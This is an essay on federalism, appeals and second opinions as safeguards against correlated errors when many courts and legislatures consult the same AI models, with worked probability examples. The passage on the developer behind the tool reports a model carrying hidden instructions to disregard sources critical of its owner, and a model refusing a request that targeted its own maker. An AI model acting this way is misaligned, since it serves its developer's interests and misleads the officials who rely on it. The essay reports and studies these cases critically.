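# Federal and polycentric institutions as safeguards against shared errors of judgment

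## Why decisions are divided among many institutions

Most large societies divide the power to make decisions. A national parliament makes some laws and provincial parliaments make others. A trial judge rules on a case, and a higher court can overturn the ruling. A hospital asks a second pathologist to read a slide before the surgeon operates. One of the many arguments for these arrangements is that when several bodies decide, a single body's mistake does less harm and is more likely to be noticed. This protection depends on differences between the bodies, because dividing a decision among them achieves very little if they all get the same question wrong. Since late 2022, many of these bodies have started to take advice from the same few artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

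### How societies divide decisions

Federalism divides decisions on the largest scale. The political scientist Ronald Watts described a federal order as one that combines "shared rule and self-rule", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) takes its definition from him. A national government rules on some matters for everyone, member units (states, provinces, cantons) rule themselves on others, and each level has final authority within its own field. Someone in Ontario or Bavaria therefore lives under two sets of authorities. Many unitary states also give powers to their regions, but the central legislature can usually revoke them at will, whereas a federal constitution typically stops either level from changing the division alone. A member state can therefore keep disagreeing with the national government, sometimes for generations.

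An appeal concerns a single case. The losing party asks a higher court to review the decision and change it if it was wrong. Officials do not have to search for mistakes because the losing party, who has the strongest motive to find them, does so.

A second opinion is a fresh judgment of the same case by another qualified person. Patients ask for one before surgery. Journals, grant-makers and research ethics committees make it routine by sending the same paper or proposal to several reviewers. The second doctor normally cannot overrule the first, but the patient learns whether two trained people agree.

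A polycentric order is looser than a federation. It has several formally independent centres of authority whose responsibilities overlap. They adjust to one another's actions, often without a document that sets out in advance who handles what. The safety of a carton of milk may depend on a county inspector, a state agriculture department, a national food regulator and the supermarket's own auditors, and any of them may catch what the others missed.

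Decisions are seldom divided among institutions mainly to catch errors. The case for federalism usually starts from liberty. A divided state is harder for one faction to capture, minority nations can keep control of their language and schooling, more citizens can take part in governing, and laws can fit local tastes. Ballotpedia's *Arguments in support of federalism* quotes the law professor Michael McConnell, who puts the fit with local tastes first among these reasons because a national government has to choose one approach for everybody. Appeals keep the law consistent across courtrooms and assure the losing side of a hearing. Federalism would still serve several of these purposes, such as letting Quebec run its schools in French, even if every member government made the same mistakes.

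### Variation, visibility and correction

James Madison made an early version of the argument about mistakes in 1787, in the tenth of the *Federalist* papers, the essays that urged Americans to adopt their present constitution. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasons that a "wicked project" is less likely to spread through the whole Union than through one member state. Keeping an error inside one jurisdiction is called *containment*. Madison's examples of wicked projects included paper money, the abolition of debts and the equal division of property. Some readers may support one or more of these policies, which illustrates a drawback of containment, that it holds back good ideas along with bad ones.

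Containing a mistake limits the number of people it hurts, but more is needed to discover and end it. Three conditions together can be used to test any safeguard of this kind, from a constitution to a second reading of an X-ray.

*Variation* means that the deciders sometimes reach different answers to the same question. Freedom to differ is not enough. If fifty state legislatures are free to choose and all pass the same bad law, it binds as many people as a national statute would, and no state has a neighbor with a different law.

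*Visibility* means that somebody can see both the difference and its results. Most of it comes from *comparators*, which are jurisdictions, courts or reviewers that decided the same question differently. Ballotpedia lists the argument that other states owe California a debt for its "demonstration of how not to deregulate electricity". California's experiment ended in blackouts and soaring prices in 2000 and 2001, and states that had kept their old rules could compare their power bills with California's.

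*Correction* means that someone who sees an error has the authority to act on it. An appeal court can reverse a ruling, a legislature can repeal a statute, voters can replace the legislature, and a patient can decline an operation.

Any one of these safeguards can be missing while the others are in place. Two hospitals may treat the same illness differently for twenty years without anybody comparing their records. A reviewer may see that a study is unsafe but have no power to stop it. The safeguards can also interfere with each other. Appeal courts correct individual rulings partly to make the law uniform, but once it is uniform, a bad rule can no longer be compared with alternatives in use.

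Differing policies are also weaker evidence of error than they seem. Two states may set different speed limits because one is flat and empty and the other is mountainous, and both may be right. Even when one of them must be wrong, the disagreement shows people where to look for the error but not which state made it.

Some philosophers doubt that dividing authority helps anyone learn very much. Defenders of federalism often cite the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill on the value of "experiments in living". But Mill also thought that decentralisation sacrifices some knowledge, because a central authority can gather what every locality has found out. Da Silva's *A Millian Case against Epistemic Arguments for Federalism* argues that such considerations undercut the usual appeals to experiment, diversity and participation. I think this is a serious objection to the claim that federalism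 produces more knowledge than a unitary state would. The claim that dividing authority makes mistakes easier to see is more modest. A central government might well make fewer mistakes than fifty states do, but its mistakes would still be harder to see because everyone would be living under them.

### Errors that come together

Four cars leave one town for a wedding in another, and all four drivers follow the same navigation app. Its map doesn't show that a bridge on the route has recently closed, so all four cars turn round at the river and miss the ceremony. Each driver was free to ignore the app. If one of them had asked a neighbour who crosses the river every day, that car would have arrived, and its passengers could have rung the others.

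The drivers made a *correlated error*, a mistake that different decision-makers make on the same questions more often than chance would produce. Two doctors who each misread one scan in ten, for unrelated reasons, will both misread the same scan about one time in a hundred. If they learned from the same faulty textbook, they may both be wrong on the same scan nearly one time in ten, and a patient who gets two matching opinions learns almost nothing from the second. Most real cases fall between these extremes, and a simple formula converts a correlated group's opinions into an equivalent number of fully independent ones.

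Separate human institutions have always shared some errors of judgment. Judges attend the same few law schools, legislators copy one another's bills, and whole professions have shared a prejudice. Madison's reassurance that a large federation would contain factions held only to the extent that the same passion did not take hold in all the states at once.

The drivers' mistake was about a fact, whereas a *moral error* is a moral judgment, or a law based on one, that is wrong. Philosophers disagree deeply about what makes a moral judgment wrong. Some think that moral truths hold regardless of what anyone believes, and others think that they depend on what people would accept after careful reflection. Most theories allow us to say that a law permitting one person to own another was a mistake, which is all this definition requires.

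Moral errors are harder to catch than gaps in a map. A driver discovers a river missing from the map on reaching it, but a legislature that has wrongly stripped a group of its rights gets no such signal. The people harmed often have the least say, and officials may sincerely believe that the law is working as it should. Comparison with other states is therefore more useful for catching moral errors, because people can point to a neighboring state that treats the same group as equals and remains stable.

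### The same adviser everywhere

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, defines a *large language model* as an AI model that learns from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word in a sentence. Companies then train the model further to answer questions, draft documents and follow instructions. The products officials encounter most often are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot.

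The best AI models are now very good at law, which is a good reason to consult one. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, report that the leading model scores nearly 89 per cent on LegalBench, a widely used set of legal reasoning tasks. They also describe a blinded comparison in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to those of fellow professors about three times in four.

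The remaining errors have a common source, though. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warned judges that a model's account of the law often relies heavily on American and historic material, and that its output will reflect errors and biases in the training text. Tribunals in Leeds and Cardiff might ask about the same point and both receive the American rule. Newer models probably do better on English law than those of 2025 did, and a judge can look the rule up. A moral leaning would be harder to spot, because judges can't check it against a statute.

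Two judges who put the same question to the same AI model may get differently worded answers, as Sir Colin Birss, head of the Chancery Division of the High Court, told London solicitors in *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). These answers are still not independent opinions, because both can reflect the same bias in the model.

A *shared adviser* is a single source of advice that many formally separate deciders consult, such as a textbook or a consultant who works for every state government. A language model can advise far more deciders at once, on any subject they raise.

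Several countries are already partway to that position. According to Birss, every judge in England and Wales has access to a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot and to a system developed by the courts service and the justice ministry. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice policy brief* (2026) adds that judges, lawyers and people who represent themselves increasingly use ChatGPT and Claude informally. The same model may therefore be used in preparing the claim, the defence and the judgment.

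In March 2026, the US Senate's administrators allowed staff to use Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT for official work (The Spokesman-Review, *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*), including work with the chamber's official data (FedScoop, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*). In the House of Representatives, staff and outside groups draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT, according to Stan (2026), *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, which draws on Politico's coverage. In a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges cited by Ho and Martin, more than 60 per cent had used some AI tool in their work.

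Government purchasing adds to this tendency. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates bulk deals for the US government, lists general-purpose AI offers from five outside companies on its *Buy SI* page ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI). When GSA announced its latest agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, it opened the terms to all three branches of the federal government and to state, local and tribal governments. A single contract now covers bodies that the constitution separated so that they could check one another.

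A contract shows that officials can consult a model, but not that they do, and still less that they follow its advice. Federal judges, for instance, are more likely to use the AI inside legal research services such as Westlaw and Lexis than ChatGPT or Claude. Countries also differ in how strongly they direct the use of AI. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes strong central direction of court AI in Brazil and a national model for the courts in China, whereas American courts have been cautious and have mostly experimented individually. Even a fragmented system could converge if all its parts buy from the same few companies.

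The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, of October 2026, commits the judges of England and Wales to AI that supports their decisions without replacing them and that safeguards judicial independence. If courts, legislatures and reviewers everywhere kept the same commitment and consulted the same model, each official would remain free to reject its advice, but would usually find it persuasive after reading it with care. The states, appeals and review panels would all still exist. If the model were right more often than the officials it advised, it would reduce the total number of mistakes, perhaps by a great deal. But the mistakes it did make could appear in every jurisdiction at once, and in the appeal court too, with few people anywhere having decided otherwise.

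## How a shared error cancels the advantage of numbers

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that a court has to answer a yes-or-no question, and that each of its judges gets such questions right 80 per cent of the time. If three judges vote separately, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, and with five judges it is right about 94 per cent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785, in his *jury theorem*, that the majority's chance of being right keeps rising toward certainty as the group grows (counting only odd-numbered groups, to avoid ties) if two premises hold. Every voter must have the same chance of being right, and it must be above one half. The voters must also be independent, which means that learning that one of them was wrong does not change the probability that another was.

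Each voter is like one toss of a coin weighted towards the truth. If the coin has a 51% chance of landing heads, a large enough number of tosses will almost always produce a majority of heads.

When voters are more often wrong than right, the theorem's conclusion reverses, and a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. If most people in an era share a moral prejudice, the typical judge of that era does worse than a coin toss on the questions it affects, and adding judges from the same era makes the wrong verdict more likely. The theorem also assumes that a right answer exists before anyone votes. *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) notes that a moral standard built up by a society would meet this assumption, as long as the society had settled it before the vote.

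Independence is harder to achieve than competence. Jurors who never speak to each other and vote in secret can still make the same mistake, because they heard the same witnesses, share a language and its concepts, and sat in the same hot courtroom. If a lying witness seems honest, most of the twelve will probably believe the lie, and a jury of twelve hundred would do no better. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore replaced Condorcet's theorem with a more modest one, in which large groups are still more accurate than small ones but remain fallible. Roughly, a very large group that shares its evidence is right as often as that evidence points to the truth.

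### The effective number

We can work out how many independent deciders a correlated group is worth by scoring each decider 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If each is wrong with probability p, each score has variance σ² = p(1 − p), a measure of its spread. The share of the group that is wrong is the average of the n scores.

To find the variance of that average, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of deciders, and divide by n². The correlation ρ between two deciders is their covariance divided by σ², so if ρ is the average correlation, each pair contributes ρσ² on average. That gives:

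variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A group of m fully independent deciders with the same error rate has a variance of σ² / m. Set the two equal, solve for m, and the result is the *effective number*:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A group of n members is as informative as n independent judges when ρ, the correlation between their errors, is 0, but only as informative as one judge when ρ is 1. Survey statisticians have long made the same correction, because ten interviews on one street provide less information about a country than ten interviews scattered across it.

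As n grows, the effective number approaches 1 / ρ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of only 0.1, fifty deciders are worth about 8.5 independent ones, five hundred about 9.8, and no number of them more than ten. Copies of one AI model can be much more strongly correlated. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 among ten copies of a small model, which made them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

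The effective number describes how much the share of wrong deciders varies from one question to the next. It does not give the chance that a majority is wrong, or that everyone is, and two groups with the same ρ can differ on both.

### Fifty jurisdictions and one adviser

Suppose fifty jurisdictions face the same question, which has one right answer and one wrong one. Each has a 20 per cent chance of error, independently of the rest. On average ten are wrong, and the chance that a majority is wrong is about one in two million. That chance matters even though the jurisdictions never vote together, because judges and legislators often treat the number of other states that have a rule as evidence in its favour.

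Suppose the jurisdictions now all share an adviser that errs only 5 per cent of the time. On any question, each has an 80 per cent chance of following the adviser (the adoption rate) and otherwise judges for itself. Voting theorists have studied this arrangement since Boland, Proschan and Tong's *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (1989), though they call the adviser an "opinion leader".

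Each jurisdiction's error rate falls to 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 8 per cent, so on average four of the fifty are wrong instead of ten. But the actual number is seldom four. Nineteen times in twenty the adviser is right, and only about two jurisdictions are wrong, both among those that judged for themselves. In the remaining case the adviser is wrong, and about 42 jurisdictions are wrong at once.

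Two jurisdictions' errors are linked only when both follow the adviser, so their covariance is 0.8 × 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.95), or 0.0304. Each jurisdiction's own variance is 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0736. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation ρ of about 0.41, and so an effective number of about 2.4. The chance that a majority is wrong has risen from one in two million to one in twenty, because when the adviser is wrong, a majority is now nearly always wrong too.

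| Adoption rate | Wrong on average | Wrong when the adviser errs | ρ | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 50% | 6.25 | 30 | 0.11 | 7.9 |
| 80% | 4 | 42 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 98% | 2.65 | 49.2 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 50 | 1 | 1 |

Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, worked out how much influence an opinion leader can have before a large group can no longer outvote the leader's mistakes. The share of deciders who adopt the leader's opinion has to stay below Δp / (1 + Δp), where Δp is the gap between a decider's chance of choosing the right answer alone and the chance of choosing the wrong one. If each jurisdiction is right 80 per cent of the time on its own, the gap is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, and the limit is 37.5 per cent. At that limit, 62.5 per cent of jurisdictions still judge for themselves and 80 per cent of those get the answer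 right, which is exactly half of all jurisdictions. Above the limit, adding jurisdictions makes a wrong majority more certain when the leader errs.

At full adoption there is a 5 per cent chance that all fifty are wrong, with no jurisdiction that decided differently to compare them with. Stopping just short of full adoption doesn't help much. At 98 per cent adoption, when the adviser is wrong, each jurisdiction has a 1.6 per cent chance of being right (a 2 per cent chance of judging alone, times 0.8), and the chance that at least one of the fifty is right is about 55 per cent. The other forty-nine might also dismiss a lone dissenter as a crank. Some proposals would therefore deliberately keep a few jurisdictions from using the adviser.

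The example assumes that a jurisdiction's choice to ignore the adviser is pure chance, unrelated to the quality of the advice. Real officials presumably override advice more often when it looks wrong to them, and if they can spot bad advice, fewer than 42 jurisdictions will follow it. The result therefore depends on how often jurisdictions follow the adviser when it errs, and for a persuasive adviser that rate could be almost as high as on any other question.

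The example also overstates the advantage of the old arrangement by assuming that the fifty jurisdictions start out independent. If human habit and shared schooling had already given them a correlation of 0.1, their effective number would start at 8.5 instead of 50, and the adviser would reduce it to about 2.3.

### Separate programmers, common mistakes

Software engineers once made the same generous assumption, that separate teams make unrelated mistakes. The promised reliability of *N-version programming* depends on it. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and computers run all the versions at once and take the majority's output. The Airbus A310 used a two-program variant to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected itself whenever the two programs disagreed by more than a set amount.

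*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of this idea. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The experimenters told them not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 trial cases to enter the experiment. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

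Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99 per cent of the cases. Yet two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as the 126 or so such cases expected if the programs had failed independently at the measured rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Nothing suggests that the students copied. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up in programs from both universities. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, some programmers measured the angle at one of the points. They remembered that an angle of zero means a straight line but forgot that 180 degrees does too. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of all the faults appeared in more than one program.

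Knight and Leveson offered several explanations for such shared errors. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places. Or ordinary testing may catch the idiosyncratic mistakes and leave the common ones. If litigation and complaints filter laws in the same way, the errors that survive for years in one state would disproportionately be ones that other states share, so comparing neighbouring states would be least useful for finding the errors that remain.

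The experiment covered one small program, and 21 of the 27 programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs and that the method could still be useful, since a larger number of versions might make up for the dependence. Some proponents of N-version programming still attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misstating it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made extra versions cheap, and people have started to experiment with many versions again. But 27 versions from one model would lack even the independence that came from having 27 different people write them.

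### Fewer errors, but larger ones

A good shared adviser reduces the average number of errors, but those that remain are rarer, larger and harder to see. Whether this is an improvement depends mainly on what happens after an error.

Some harm is reversible, such as that from a badly designed licensing rule that costs each jurisdiction about the same every year until its legislature repeals it. The total harm is then the number of jurisdictions in error multiplied by the years the error lasts. Suppose that when jurisdictions decide alone, ten are wrong on a typical question and need five years to notice, with forty neighbours doing otherwise. The result is fifty jurisdiction-years of harm. If every jurisdiction follows the adviser, an average of 2.5 are in error, so the harm reaches fifty jurisdiction-years only if the adviser's errors last twenty years. For reversible harm of this kind, the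 adviser is the better choice unless its mistakes take more than four times as long to correct.

People would probably notice many practical errors without any comparison between states. If a new road layout kills people, for example, the accident figures will show it. But people often notice moral errors only by looking at a neighbouring state. Without that comparison, a moral error that would have lasted one generation could plausibly last four or more.

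Irreversible harms are of two kinds. A wrongful execution cannot be undone, but each one is a separate loss, so an adviser that reduces their average number saves lives. Other irreversible losses are much worse when they happen everywhere. If ten states poison their rivers and wipe out a native fish, the other forty can restock them, but if all fifty do it, no fish remain to restock the rivers. For losses of this kind, what matters is the chance that every jurisdiction makes the same error. That chance is negligible for fifty independent jurisdictions, but with the shared adviser it is about one in 120,000 at 80 per cent adoption, one in 45 at 98 per cent, and one in 20 at full adoption.

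In an intermediate case, harm might grow with the square of the number of jurisdictions in error, so that fifty errors at once are a hundred times as bad as five. The average harm is then 108 units with no adviser, 94 with 80 per cent adoption and 125 with full adoption. On these numbers, a widely used adviser is better than none, but one that every jurisdiction follows is worse than having none.

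### Choices that are sensible one at a time

Everyone in the fifty-jurisdiction example acts sensibly. A governor who starts following the adviser cuts the state's own error rate from 20 per cent to 5, but every other state loses an independent case to compare with its own. Financial regulators know this pattern well, and some researchers tried to model it after the crash of 2007 to 2009.

A bank that spreads its money over many kinds of loan is less likely to fail than one that puts it all into a single kind. But if all banks spread their money in the same way, they are more likely to fail together. Suppose there are two banks and two kinds of loan, mortgages and farm loans. Each year, each kind of loan independently has an 8 per cent chance of a bad loss, just big enough to ruin a bank that holds nothing else, and a 2 per cent chance of a crash twice as bad. If one bank holds only mortgages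 and the other only farm loans, each fails 10 per cent of the time, but both fail together only 1 per cent of the time. If each bank splits its money equally between the two, it fails when either kind of loan crashes or when both have a bad loss, which happens 4.6 per cent of the time. Each bank has more than halved its own risk, but because the banks now hold the same loans, whenever one fails, the other does too. The chance that both fail has therefore risen from 1 per cent to 4.6 per cent.

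*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale and colleagues, 2011) analyses this conflict in a more general model. Each bank wants the mix of assets that makes its own failure least likely. A regulator who cares especially about avoiding several failures at once would prefer the banks to hold different mixes, even if that makes some of them a little less safe. Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) concluded that making individual banks safer may make the whole system more dangerous. The regulator's preference for avoiding simultaneous failures plays the same part as the squared harm did above.

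The computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved the first formal result of this kind about algorithms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In farming, monoculture means planting one crop everywhere, and the usual worry is that a single disease will destroy it. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared algorithm can do damage even without such a shock.

In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm and it ranks an excellent candidate too low, both miss that person. The second firm might have found the candidate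 if it had used its own evaluator.

The theorem requires two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on the same list. A firm that chooses second must also do better when the firm ahead of it ranks less accurately. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would do better to adopt, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would be better off if both had kept their human evaluators. Braess's paradox is a similar result, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

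The damage is often small. In one example with three candidates, the firms are about 4 per cent worse off than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms, the loss is about 0.2 per cent. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking has no effect, and under certain others a firm can do better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. A sufficiently accurate algorithm leaves both firms better off. Kleinberg and Raghavan added that the harm would be hard to notice, because quality is slightly lower all the time and there is no visible failure.

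Later research focused mostly on the people being judged. If every employer uses the same algorithm, one bad score can get an applicant rejected everywhere, which Bommasani and colleagues (2022) called outcome homogenization in *Picking on the Same Person*. The average applicant may still do well. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, summarise an argument by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that about as many people are hired under such a monoculture, and that applicants the algorithm rates highly receive several offers and can choose the job they want. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss of total welfare in a hiring market with shared advice and concluded that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk there, but left open whether this holds in other models.

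These results do not transfer directly to governments. When one firm hires a candidate, the others lose that candidate, whereas fifty states can all pass the same good law, so the states would escape the loss that Kleinberg and Raghavan identified. But the firms in their model hire only once and never compare results afterwards. The model therefore leaves out the most serious harm of uniformity in a federation, which is that no state is left with a different policy to compare against.

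## Institutional independence and epistemic independence

In the fifty-jurisdiction example, no one gives anyone else orders. Each state can ignore the adviser, and no other state can punish it for doing so, which is most of what independence means in a constitution. Yet when 80 per cent of the states follow the adviser and it is wrong, about 42 of the fifty are wrong too.

*Institutional independence* is a decider's freedom from others' orders, rewards and punishments. Judges have it if no minister can dismiss them over an unwelcome ruling. *Epistemic independence* is the degree to which one decider's errors are unrelated to another's, given the facts of the case. The definition includes the facts because two good judges agree most of the time simply by being right. They lack epistemic independence only if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other more likely.

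Deciders can have either kind without the other.

| Case | Free from orders? | Errors unrelated? |
|---|---|---|
| Courts in two countries with different languages, textbooks and advisers | Yes | Mostly |
| Fifty sovereign states that consult one AI model | Yes | No |
| Two employees of one hospital who read a scan without seeing each other's report | No | Mostly |
| Regional offices that must apply their ministry's manual | No | No |

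Two hospital employees check the same scans for tumours. The hospital sets their pay and can dismiss either of them, but their errors are mostly independent. If one misses a tumour because of a bad night's sleep, the other will probably still see it, though both may miss a very faint one.

The two kinds of independence affect each other. If the head of the department starts asking why the readings differ, the second reader will soon learn to match the first. Institutional independence therefore protects people who disagree and want to act on their views, but it cannot make them disagree.

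### What the law protects

The law of judicial independence deals almost entirely with institutional independence. England's Act of Settlement of 1701 ended the Crown's power to dismiss judges at will. The US Constitution lets federal judges keep their posts "during good Behaviour" and forbids Congress to cut their pay while they serve. These rules remove the two easiest ways for a government to pressure a judge.

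Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The European Court of Human Rights judges a tribunal's independence by how its members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure and whether the tribunal appears independent. In *Findlay v United Kingdom* (1997), it found against a British court-martial in which the officer who appointed the members outranked them all and played a central part in the prosecution.

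The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct, an international code that a group of senior judges completed in 2002, require judges to decide on their own assessment of the facts, free from improper influence "direct or indirect, from any quarter or for any reason". They also require judges to be independent of their fellow judges.

The European court's questions mostly don't cover a company whose model shapes the reasoning of thousands of judges without commanding any of them, because the company doesn't appoint, pay or threaten those judges. The clearest exception is a lawsuit in which the company is a party, because the other side could reasonably doubt the impartiality of a court that had drafted its ruling with the company's product.

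The wording of the Bangalore Principles is wide enough to cover influence from an AI supplier, but it binds the judge, not the supplier. A judge who signs an AI model's draft unread has arguably broken the code by making no assessment of the facts. A judge who reads the draft, considers it and finds it convincing has done nothing wrong, just like a judge convinced by a good textbook. A thousand judges could therefore be convinced by the same mistaken draft without any of them breaking the code.

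It is not obvious that the law should treat it as a defect when AI gives similar answers to different judges. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) compares common law courts in the United States, Britain and Australia with courts in China. Common law courts judge an AI tool's reliability by its accuracy in the individual case, which the opposing lawyers can contest. Chinese courts pursue reliability across the whole system through central oversight, and their judges have welcomed AI as a means of standardisation. Whether similar answers are good or bad depends on which of these aims a court has. Litigants also have an interest in uniformity, since a person sentenced in one city would want the same sentence as someone who did the same thing in another.

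### The developer behind the tool

Some American judges have consulted AI models on the "ordinary meaning" of words, which often decides how a court reads a statute or contract. Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta did so in a dispute over whether insurance for "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, argue that a judge who relies on a model this way hands part of the decision to the company that built it.

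They argue that a model that has only learned to predict text may reflect common usage fairly well. But companies then train it further, in a step known as *post-training*, on a much smaller set of examples. A small number of researchers and contract workers write many of those examples, and other AI models write a growing share. Curl and colleagues trace ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "delve" to data workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is common in formal English. After post-training, therefore, an answer about what "landscaping" means reflects the company's choices as well as common usage.

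A company can also change those choices at any time, and outsiders have no reliable way to check what it has changed. Users of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered hidden instructions to disregard sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company's head of engineering blamed an employee and said that xAI had reversed the change. Curl and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o3-mini for existing laws that could inspire a statute aimed at large technology companies such as OpenAI, and the model refused. When they named OpenAI's competitor Anthropic instead, it suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act.

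This evidence shows that developers can tilt a model's answers and that at least one has done so in its owner's favour, but not that a tilt has ever changed a court's ruling. A refusal by one early-2025 model could have had an innocent cause. Users found the Grok instruction, which was written in plain English, but a bias that came from thousands of training examples would be much harder to find.

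Judges also rely on law clerks to research cases and draft opinions, but Curl and colleagues argue that judges choose, employ and supervise their clerks, and that most would object to a clerk who took instructions from OpenAI. Dictionaries have publishers too, but a dictionary only defines a word in general. A judge can ask a model whether a particular trampoline counts as landscaping, and so is likely to defer to it more.

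A more important difference between clerks and models for correlated error is that each judge hires different clerks. A clerk with a peculiar view of contract law affects one judge's work for a year or two, while a model with the same peculiarity affects every judge who uses it. If the developer intends this, it weakens the judges' institutional independence in a way the traditional rules were not written to prevent, because the influence involves no order, reward or punishment. Even if the developer doesn't intend it, judges who are free of outside control will still make the same mistakes as one another.

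### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose a legislator who knows little about a subject hears that forty courts have reached the same conclusion. How much weight should the legislator give to that number? Philosophers have debated a general version of this question since Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many others take each side.

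Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from a thousand followers who agree, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the point precisely. Let H be the claim in dispute. When a first expert, X, asserts H, the novice should multiply the odds that H is true by the ratio

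P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false)

If a second expert, Y, then agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again, by

P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)

Y's agreement is evidence for H only if this second ratio is greater than 1, meaning that Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y always agrees with X, the ratio is 1/1 and the odds don't change. They also don't change if Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time whether X is right or wrong, because the ratio is then 0.8/0.8.

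Goldman did not say that everyone who learns from an expert is a mere follower. Y might listen to X's reasons, look for objections that X had missed, and agree only after finding that those objections fail. Y's agreement then counts, because Y could have caught an error.

Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and rejected the principle that dependent opinions add no support. She argued that people do add support when they depend on a source *autonomously*, by assessing its reliability and watching for reasons to doubt it. People who parrot the source add none, but she attributed this to their irrationality and saw no need for a special rule about dependence.

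Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, replied with a case in which everyone is rational. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90 per cent of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. They may never have met, and each may have discovered the method alone. If they all say that a particular chicken is male, the probability that it is male is still only 90 per cent. Barnett concluded that a second opinion adds nothing if someone who knew the first could have predicted it with certainty. Fifty sovereign states that separately put the same question to the same model, and always accept its answer, are in the same position as the chicken-sexers.

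Adding a little randomness to a copied judgment doesn't make it independent evidence. In another of Barnett's examples, a student rolls a die in a logic exam, copies a neighbour's answer on any number from one to five and writes the opposite on a six. The student's answers are unpredictable and usually right, but anyone who has seen the neighbour's paper learns nothing from them. The same is true of random differences between the answers one model gives to two judges.

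David Coady raised a different objection in *When experts disagree* (2007). He argued that Goldman's principle is not true in general, because even an uncritical follower can add evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe his example of a weather forecaster. If several sensible people trust the same forecaster, a newcomer to the city has more reason to believe tomorrow's forecast. These people may know nothing about the weather but still be good judges of forecasters.

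Coady seems right about the newcomer, who didn't know beforehand that the forecaster had earned anyone's trust. In Barnett's treatment of a similar case, the follower's favourable assessment of the source adds support, but once an observer knows about that assessment, each later act of copying adds nothing. Other states therefore learn something about a model when one state's courts test it thoroughly and adopt it, but they learn nothing more about the five-hundredth case when those courts follow the model's advice in it. Even the adoptions may not be separate evidence, because forty states that chose a model based on the same benchmark scores have in effect tested it once.

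### Opinion leaders and common causes

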